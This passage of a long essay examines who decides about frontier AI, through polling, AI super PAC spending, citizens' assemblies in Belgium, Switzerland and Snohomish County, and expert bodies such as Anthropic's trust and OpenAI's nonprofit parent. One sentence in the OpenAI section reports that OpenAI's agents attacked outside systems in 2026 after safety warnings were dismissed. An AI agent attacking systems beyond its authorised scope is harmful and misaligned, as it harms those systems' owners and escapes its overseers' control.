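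Annenberg's figures suggest that fear of AI is not the main reason people oppose data centres. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centres almost as often as people who never used it (60% and 64%), although the two groups had very different hopes for the technology. Between the two surveys, opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%.

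Some of the opposition does seem to concern AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters local data centres with safeguards, support for banning them fell by 19 percentage points. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not local problems such as generator noise. The mention of safeguards may simply have made the project sound more responsible, but at least some voters appear to have wanted rules for the AI work done in the data centres.

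A local ban also has little effect on the pace of frontier AI as long as the company can build elsewhere. When Granville, Ohio, banned data centres, its voters protected Granville without deciding which models anyone may train, release or sell. Enough bans could eventually make computing power scarce and slow development, which some campaigners may want, but few residents can have expected their own vote to do that. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure cancer could vote for the ban without contradiction, and someone who wants all frontier development to stop could have no objection to a well-run data centre in the next county.

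### What $79 million bought

People in the engaged minority also took part in the midterms by spending money. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

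The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. Five million people would have to give $10 each to match the two investors' gifts. Verba, Schlozman and Brady saw money as the most unequal form of political participation, and AI politics is an extreme case of that inequality.

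Both networks' spending had poor results. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side gained much. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive November race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races also lost.

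This is weak evidence of a public verdict on the AI industry, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally. Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by 5 November, and a Republican backed by AI money would probably have struggled anyway. The AI networks also avoided most close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

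Some widely quoted figures combine AI with cryptocurrency, which spent about twice as much. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The largest loss was a $64 million crypto campaign in Ohio's Senate race. A later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), explains that crypto groups spread small sums over safe seats to reward loyal politicians and improve their own win rate, and that much of the groups' power comes from politicians' fear of them.

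If AI groups work in the same way, a legislator in a safe seat may still remember who helped. The midterms showed that heavy spending could not reliably win elections for the industry's favoured candidates. They are much weaker evidence of whether voters agreed with those candidates on AI, since few voters were choosing based on that issue.

### A survey that could settle the dispute

No poll has put the same questions to people who make decisions about frontier AI and people who stay out. A survey could compare them by interviewing a random sample of the public alongside laboratory staff, officials, campaigners and large donors. With 1,000 people who stay out and 300 who take part, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large disagreement.

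The survey should ask about actual decisions and include their downsides. Almost everybody wants safe AI, so a question about safety alone would reveal little. The survey could ask whether a company should delay a model by six months if the delay would lower the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 but also hold up a useful medical tool. It should also ask what values a model should have, which pollsters have studied much less than regulation. Different people should get different wordings, and everyone should answer again six months later, so that answers that depend on the wording or change at random can count for less.

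Interviewers should also ask people who stay out why they do. They could offer each person a real chance to take part, such as a paid evening of reading followed by a vote that legislators had promised to consider. Some would decline because they didn't care, and others because they trusted somebody else to choose. Interviewers could then ask the second group whom they trusted, from a list that included the heads of the AI companies, and what would make them withdraw that trust.

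The survey would have to include people outside the United States, since Americans are only about 4% of humanity. It would also need to pay reluctant people enough to answer, because a survey without them would miss many of the people who stay out of decisions about AI.

Defenders of each view should say before the interviews begin what result would change their minds. In the three-person example of the swing voter's curse, abstaining stopped making sense once the informed person had a 40% chance of wanting the opposite of what the others wanted. If people who stay out and the engaged minority chose differently on half of the survey's decisions, the case for leaving those decisions to the minority would fail even by that generous standard. The delegation view would gain a lot of support if most people who stay out named the present decision-makers as the people they trust, and still did so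 six months later. That looks unlikely, because only 21% of Americans put AI companies among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

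## What citizens' assemblies on AI have shown

Citizens' assemblies use a small group to try to find out what people who stay out of decisions about AI would want after studying the subject for a few weekends. A survey can only find out what they want today. Whether the group can speak for everyone else depends on who volunteers, how far the organisers steer them, and whether outsiders accept what they decide. Since 2022, companies, governments and a university have run enough of these exercises to test some of the claims.

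### What three companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to write a constitution for an AI model from the public's suggestions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on a website called Polis, but never met or talked. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

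Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one agreed with a statement. More than two thirds of all participants would support it, but it would score only

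0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with roughly 85% support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still "a kind of rule by the majority". That is true, but the cut-off is much harder to meet than the one in an ordinary vote. A more serious weakness is that a minority too small to form its own group could lose every time.

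The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without the filter had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 poll in which only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public, and those people already had the least say over AI.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model was less biased across nine social dimensions. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. Even so, Anthropic made little use of the public's input. According to *Democratic AI is Possible*, the company used one of the public's clauses to train a released model. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution was again the work of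 a small team and its reviewers.

OpenAI first funded ten outside teams, in 2023, to develop methods for public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, reports that it drew nearly 1,000 applicants and thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. OpenAI then turned to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort, in which OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the document. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made changes where they did not.

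Those changes went into rules OpenAI was using, which is more than most consultations achieve. But the company decided what to ask and which changes to adopt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", though in Lazar and Pascal's terms the feedback is an input rather than control.

Meta's Community Forums came closer to an assembly, because members discussed the questions in small groups. After its 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, Meta held two on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how to handle cultural differences, and what data to keep. The results informed Meta's policies and products but did not bind the company.

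All three companies asked how their products should behave, but gave participants no chance to say how fast the companies should build more capable models, or whether they should build them at all.

### Panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Washington State

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024 to bring together 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, for three weekends on AI. The ministry asked them how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it carried, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

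The members agreed almost unanimously on nine key messages. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), they wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and people to stay involved in the decisions AI systems make. They also warned that monopolies held by a few companies could endanger democracy. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, found many of the messages similar to those of a British panel held in November 2023. The similarity is mildly reassuring, though messages this broad would probably resemble those of almost any panel.

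The organisers had asked for a vision rather than recommendations, partly because technical advice would soon be out of date. This made the result hard to act on, since a government can welcome a vision without doing anything. The panel also came too late to shape Europe's main AI law, the AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, before the panel first met in February. Belgian and European officials responded at a ceremony in May, and the members asked them to make sure somebody followed up on the work.

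In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, worked with the University of Geneva to convene 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. The residents chose which issues to discuss and produced 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out. The proposals included a federal office for AI, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work that people had made themselves. The centre offered the proposals to politicians and the public as a basis for discussion.

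Snohomish County, near Seattle, asked the narrower question of how its own government should use AI. The county council passed a resolution supporting the assembly, which then met over three weekends in spring 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that proposals needed 80% support to pass and that 35 did. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the total number of proposals at more than 50. The members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's systems. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 23 of 29 votes (79%), one short of passing.

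Because the question was narrow, the council received proposals it could turn into law, and councillors said they would consider doing so. Some members found the question too narrow. They learned on the first weekend that the county already used AI in many services, including a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers, and one wondered aloud why they were there. Others wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, which the facilitators considered mostly off topic. These members wrote their own recommendations in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

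### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

The Swiss assembly kept the best record of who dropped out at each stage. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people invited by letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those, or 2.5% of everyone invited, said they were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177, weighting each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

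| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Weighting worked well for education. A simple draw from the volunteers would have given about 20 of the 40 seats to people with a university-level education, and the weighted draw gave them 15. Weighting did less for political balance. Only three of the members who stated their position were on the right, and one more would have made the right's share of the group almost the same as its share of the people who answered the questionnaire.

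But the members still differed from most people. They voted regularly in Swiss referendums, very few were unemployed, and most had enough money. The organisers report this as a sign of strong civic engagement, which people who stay out of decisions lack. Weighting the volunteers cannot correct for this difference.

How much this matters depends on whether volunteers think differently from everyone else. Suppose 60% of the willing 2.5% would favour a plan after studying it, but only 45% of the others would. Support among everyone invited would then be

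0.025 × 60% + 0.975 × 45% = 45.4%.

The assembly would approve a plan that most people would reject. Weighting by education would remove this error if volunteers differed from the public only because more of them had degrees, but it would remove very little if they differed because they trust institutions more or worry more about AI.

Belgium tried to deal with the problem at the invitation stage. It sent half of its 16,200 letters to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who seldom volunteer, and offered €320, childcare and hotel rooms. The letters brought in 1,170 volunteers (7.2%) for the 60 seats. People with no more than primary schooling got two seats, when their share of the population would have given them about four, and people with higher education got 28 instead of about 25. The organisers also gave more than a third of the seats to people aged 16 to 24 to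 give the young a larger voice, which may have been a good idea but makes the panel a less accurate sample of Belgium.

Snohomish needed even more letters for each seat. The organisers posted 15,000 to fill 40 places, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. KNKX counted only 29 members, so more than a quarter of those selected seem to have dropped out, despite $500 in pay and free childcare. Before the invitations went out, The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* likened the assembly to jury duty that was "completely voluntary", but jury service gets its cross-section of the public largely because it is compulsory.

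An assembly is therefore also drawn from an engaged minority, but one that resembles the public far more than an AI company's staff does.

### How opinions moved

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire before and after the panel. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. These are very large changes for three weekends. Three members dropped out, but even if all three had given the lowest possible mark for trust, losing them would have raised the average by less than 0.1.

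The last figure is hard to reconcile with the members' report, in which they warn of rising unemployment, lost pay and threats to many professions. Perhaps they thought good policy would prevent these harms, or perhaps they were in a cheerful mood when they answered the questionnaire at the end of the last weekend.

Opinions about politics moved much less. Trust in the institutions that would receive the results barely changed, going from 2.9 to 3.0 for the Belgian government and from 3.5 to 3.4 for European institutions. Taking part did raise members' confidence that citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex subjects, from 3.8 to 4.4.

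In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) give a reason to doubt that the members simply learned more. They observed the panel and report that its organisers thought the members too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, while trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. When one member pointed out that speakers on military AI often mentioned Ukraine but never Israel, a moderator interrupted and called on somebody else.

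Petit and Oleart call the result "citizenwashing", meaning that the organisers used ordinary people to make an existing policy look democratic. Their account of the experts is damaging, because nobody can tell how much of the rise in trust came from information and how much from the choice of speakers. They are less convincing when they describe the panel's conclusions as friendly to big technology companies. The members called monopolies unsustainable and suggested a robot tax to pay for training, positions that those companies would be unlikely to take.

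Members of the Swiss assembly also came to view AI more favourably, and the change was statistically significant. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But EPFL convened the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main expert. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example. The members may well have been right, but the proposal would be more convincing if they had heard it from someone who didn't stand to gain from the funding.

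KNKX found members of the Snohomish assembly whose views had moved closer together. A software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects. Another member, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI, came to see its value for translation. The assembly published no averages that would show which kind of change was more common.

The Belgian and Swiss shifts seem to conflict with Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, in which the people who knew most about AI were the most worried. But what people learn may matter. People scored higher on the survey's test if they knew about AI's dangers, whereas the Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 useful or striking applications. Organisers could probably make an assembly more worried by changing the programme for the first afternoon.

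### Whether people outside accept the result

Outsiders can't accept a decision they have never heard of. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, which the members wrote had surprised them. Most Belgians have therefore said nothing for or against the panel's messages, and their silence is no better evidence of consent than their silence about OpenAI.

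When people do know about a minipublic, such as a citizens' assembly, its involvement can make a decision seem more legitimate to them, according to *Scaling Up?* (2022), a survey experiment in Ireland by Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (2020), by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Marien, found that people in Northern Ireland thought better of a minipublic when they saw its members as people like themselves. If that resemblance is the main attraction, Anthropic's filter had a serious drawback, because Americans who knew nothing about AI would have found nobody like themselves among the 1,002 participants.

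The hardest test is whether people accept a decision when they lose. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested this on 181 Americans recruited online. Each person voted on three proposals about work, such as a $30-an-hour minimum wage, then learned that all three decisions had gone the other way. About half had first explored a display that arranged other participants by how much they supported the proposal. They could click on a participant to hear a recording of that person talking about their life.

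Seeing the display increased people's trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of the decision by 0.77. Their willingness to comply rose by only 0.34, with weaker evidence (p = 0.06), and their opinions about the policies hardly changed. So hearing from the other side made losing feel fairer, but had less effect on whether people would go along with the result.

Some participants had also spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their own lives and views. The interview made them feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. It also removed most of the display's benefit, because for them the effect on trust was only

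0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more into the process and so took defeat harder. One participant who had been interviewed said, "When it went my way... they must have listened." Such reactions are a problem for any plan to have chatbots interview hundreds of millions of people about AI and then publish a result that many of them dislike.

The researchers had fixed the outcomes, and chose which people to show so that the majority always seemed to oppose the user. Participants came to trust a process in which their votes had no effect. The experiment shows that a well-designed display can raise perceived legitimacy even when the process has none. An AI company could use the same display honestly or dishonestly, and its users would have trouble telling the difference.

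The experiment also doesn't quite represent the people who stay out, because everyone in it voted, received money and thought about the subject for at least a few minutes. Someone who learns from the news that 1,000 strangers have approved faster AI development has done none of this, and may mind losing more than the participants did, or hardly at all.

### Consultation and binding power

*Democratic AI is Possible* sorts democratic involvement into six levels by how much power a company or government has given away. The levels imitate those engineers use for self-driving cars.

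| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Advises, on a question that the convener chose and with no duty to follow the answer |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the convener amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a decision that the convener cannot veto |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically, for instance whenever a company plans to release a new model |
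| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes |

The paper puts Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums at level 1. By the same definitions, OpenAI's surveys and the panels in Belgium, Switzerland and Snohomish belong there too, since nobody had to follow their conclusions. Anthropic could have reached level 2 without much difficulty by announcing beforehand how it would turn the public's statements into principles and on what grounds it might reject one. It would have kept its veto but would have had to justify using it.

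A higher level isn't always better. Snohomish's councillors have some right to the last word because they were elected, and the head of an AI company can't claim that right. The paper also warns that a binding process can commit everyone to a bad decision if its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative. The Belgian organisers changed the experts halfway through, so it was probably better that the panel's conclusions weren't binding.

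Meta has given up some power at level 4, because its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, and the forums it did design to be representative can so far only advise. An assembly that could speak for people who stay out would need to be representative and have binding power.

The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for community assemblies and a global assembly to become part of international AI governance. It published a white paper in 2026, sent the United Nations recommendations in July for its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Its supporters include Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart point out that firms which sell such panels have lobbied for more of them, so support from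 these firms should count for less than support from, for example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which also backs the campaign.

Governments are still convening panels too. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes one planned for autumn 2026, in which about 65 Brussels residents would advise the regional government on responsible digital technology. Landemore and Tang called in September for a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, but it remains a proposal.

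### What would change each side's mind

The criticism that organisers steer assemblies is the easiest to test. Two organisers, one friendly to the AI companies and one hostile, could each put the same question to a separate random group of 100 people and choose their own experts. Chance alone would produce a gap in support of more than about 14 percentage points only one time in 20. If the gap were 40 points, defenders should stop saying that an assembly shows what an informed public would think. If it were small, Petit and Oleart's criticism would apply to the Belgian panel but much less to assemblies in general.

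Organisers could also offer a random selection of the people who declined ten times the usual fee. Enough might accept to form an assembly of reluctant members. If they reached the same conclusions as the volunteers, it would matter much less that only 2.5% of people come forward. A large difference would mean that weighting by age and education had been correcting for the wrong characteristics.

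To test acceptance, researchers could describe a real decision on AI to a sample of the public, telling some people that an assembly made it, others that a legislature did, and others that a company did. The most important answers would come from people who disliked the decision and had taken no part in it. If they resented an assembly as much as they would a company, that would weaken the case for assemblies. If they resented an assembly less, Lafont would still object, because she opposes people deferring without being persuaded. She would need to see outsiders read the assembly's reasons and change their minds.

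Farrell thinks that assemblies don't change who holds power, so no survey would satisfy him. The evidence he would accept is a company that promised in advance to obey an assembly on whether to release a model, and kept its promise when the assembly said no, despite losing a billion dollars.

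## How expert-led bodies have served people who stay out

No citizens' assembly on AI has had binding power, but some expert-led bodies have it or something close to it. Their conduct is therefore a better test of whether a few people can be trusted to decide for everyone else. Trustees don't need the agreement of the people they decide for, so trusteeship is defensible only if they serve those who are absent and somebody can stop them when they don't.

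The most useful evidence comes from decisions where the public's interest conflicted with what a body's funders or colleagues wanted. If a product is both safe and profitable, a committee would approve it whether it was loyal to the public or to the company. The table compares three bodies that dealt with biology and four that deal with AI.

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom or what it must serve | What it can block | Who can remove it |
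|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference on gene splicing (1975) | Its scientist organisers | Nobody formally | Nothing, though funders adopted its rules | Nobody, since it met once |
| Cambridge's review board of residents (1976) | The city manager | The city | Nothing, though the council could ban research | The city's government |
| Britain's embryo research regulator (from 1991) | Government ministers | The purposes in an Act of Parliament | Any embryo research without a licence | Ministers, on limited grounds |
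| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Anthropic's public-benefit purpose | Nothing day to day, but it picks most of the board | Other trustees, when a one-year term ends |
| OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Its own directors | OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity | The release of a model | Its own directors, though state attorneys general can go to court |
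| Drafters of the EU's code for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | The aims of the EU's AI Act | Nothing | The AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | The AI companies | Their contracts and their own standards | Nothing | The AI companies |

### Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge

In July 1974 eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside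 them, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Some eminent scientists resisted new rules. James Watson had signed the letter but now wanted the pause lifted without them, and Joshua Lederberg feared that guidelines would become law. Nearly everyone still voted for restrictions, even though these would hold back their own research somewhat. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and nobody spoke for laboratory cleaners or people who lived next door. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private.

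On the day the NIH published its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's plan for a new recombinant DNA laboratory. The council asked for a pause in the riskier work, and the city manager appointed eight residents to study it. They included a nun, a heating-oil dealer, a structural engineer and the philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, who told the story in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). None of them worked on recombinant DNA. They questioned scientists from both sides for about four months.

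In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's rules and a few of their own. Laboratories would have to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and check whether the bacteria survived in the people who handled them. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February. The law also covered private companies, which the NIH's rules did not.

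The residents therefore closed a gap the experts had left. Caputo's work gives a reason to expect this, as it argues that people affected by an agency's decision often know local facts the agency could use. The residents' caution delayed the riskier experiments by about seven months, and the danger proved smaller than many had feared, so the extra rules may have added little safety. The rules didn't drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

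The Asilomar conference is good evidence that experts can restrain themselves when frightened, but much weaker evidence that they will notice everyone their work affects. The city of Cambridge could correct them because the laboratory was within its limits.

### The Warnock Committee and the regulator that followed

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first test-tube baby, the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and one leading embryologist, Anne McLaren. In their 1984 report, most of them recommended allowing licensed research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock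 also defended a limit in days because anyone can count them.

Three members rejected all research on embryos and explained why in the report. Many politicians agreed, and in February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research, but the bill ran out of time. By 1990 opinion had changed, and the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991, and required its chair and most of its members to come from outside medicine and embryo research. Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit.

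In 1996 the regulator refused to let Diane Blood use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he had not consented in writing. In 1997 the Court of Appeal found that the regulator had not properly considered her right to treatment elsewhere in the European Union. The regulator then let her take the sperm to Belgium. People still disagree about whether that was right, but Blood, who had no office or expertise, had made the experts defend their reasons in court and reconsider.

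Of the seven cases, this one best supports trusteeship. Experts advised, elected politicians decided the question of values, and a body with a lay majority applied their decision. Abiri argues that rules for AI should likewise come from institutions a society already treats as authoritative. People who believe that an embryo is a person may feel that the process was courteous but still defeated them, though they got a vote in Parliament and nearly won.

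But Britain took six years to pass a law after Warnock's report. ChatGPT didn't exist six years before the White House accord of September 2026. Britain could wait partly because researchers accepted a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime, and few of them stood to make billions of dollars by breaking it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. They choose a growing number of its directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule as one director out of five, then two, then three.

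The trustees have impressive careers outside AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists Stubbs, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The president nominated Bernanke to chair the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirmed him, whereas existing trustees chose him for the trust. Anthropic has said that trustees consult the company when choosing new members.

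In April 2026, the Trust appointed the head of the drug company Novartis to Anthropic's board, its fourth choice among seven directors. Anthropic announced that this gave the Trust's appointees a majority. One of the four resigned in May, and in October loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust's majority had lasted about a month, and the trustees had not used their power to restore it. They may have been looking for the right person, but five months is a long time to leave the company's main safeguard without its majority.

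Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives the clearest account of whom the directors must serve. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That description covers a bus driver in Lagos, whom most companies' directors have no duty to consider. But the driver has no way to enforce the balance, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to do so, and in a listed company they need shares worth $2 million or 2% of the total, whichever is less.

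The filing also creates a single share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days, while the Trust's own share has no expiry date. The arrangement protects the company from investors who might put profit ahead of safety. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the charge that they are motivated by money.

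However, the Trust is much less protected from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trustees look like a group chosen for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to choose directors who have that authority.

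The Trust's power even removes one ordinary check. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require the committee that nominates its directors to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

Kahn also reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his judgment. Still, a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to annoy it, and governments often make regulators wait before joining a firm they have overseen.

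Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for safety. As the Miami Herald (2026) reported, it released its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit flaws in critical software. But the company chose this limit itself, so the decision doesn't show that its trustees could have imposed one. There is no clear public case in which the Trust overruled the founders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, says the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly".

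### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI's trustees faced a test in November 2023. Their nonprofit board controlled the company, and no investor could outvote it. On the 17th, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were also about to sell shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

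This is strong evidence that trustees are powerless once enough money is at stake, but it isn't the proof that critics of trusteeship often take it to be. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, and trustees with a clear case might have kept more support. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its authority, that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. So nobody has yet seen what would happen if OpenAI's directors tried to stop a dangerous model. The events of 2023 did show that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can leave and take the company's value with them.

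In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would lose control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. In the October restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

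Here the public's interest prevailed over large financial interests. But elected officials with the power to go to court defended it, while the nonprofit's own directors had been willing to give up control. Voters in two American states, one of them Delaware, with about a million people, therefore had some indirect influence over a company that affects the whole world.

The Foundation also appears to have little independence from the company. When the restructuring took effect, all its directors except Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year the Foundation would have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board.

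The committee's power would have been useful before OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in 2026. Executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings. Either those warnings never reached the committee, which made its power useless, or they did and the committee still failed to prevent the attacks.

### The experts who drafted Europe's code

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments passed in 2024, sets broad duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice explaining how to meet those duties. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the experts published three drafts before the final version in July 2025.

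The experts resisted some of the pressure from industry. A week before they published their code, the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. The experts published the code anyway, and it requires makers of the most capable models to let qualified outsiders evaluate those models, with some exceptions.

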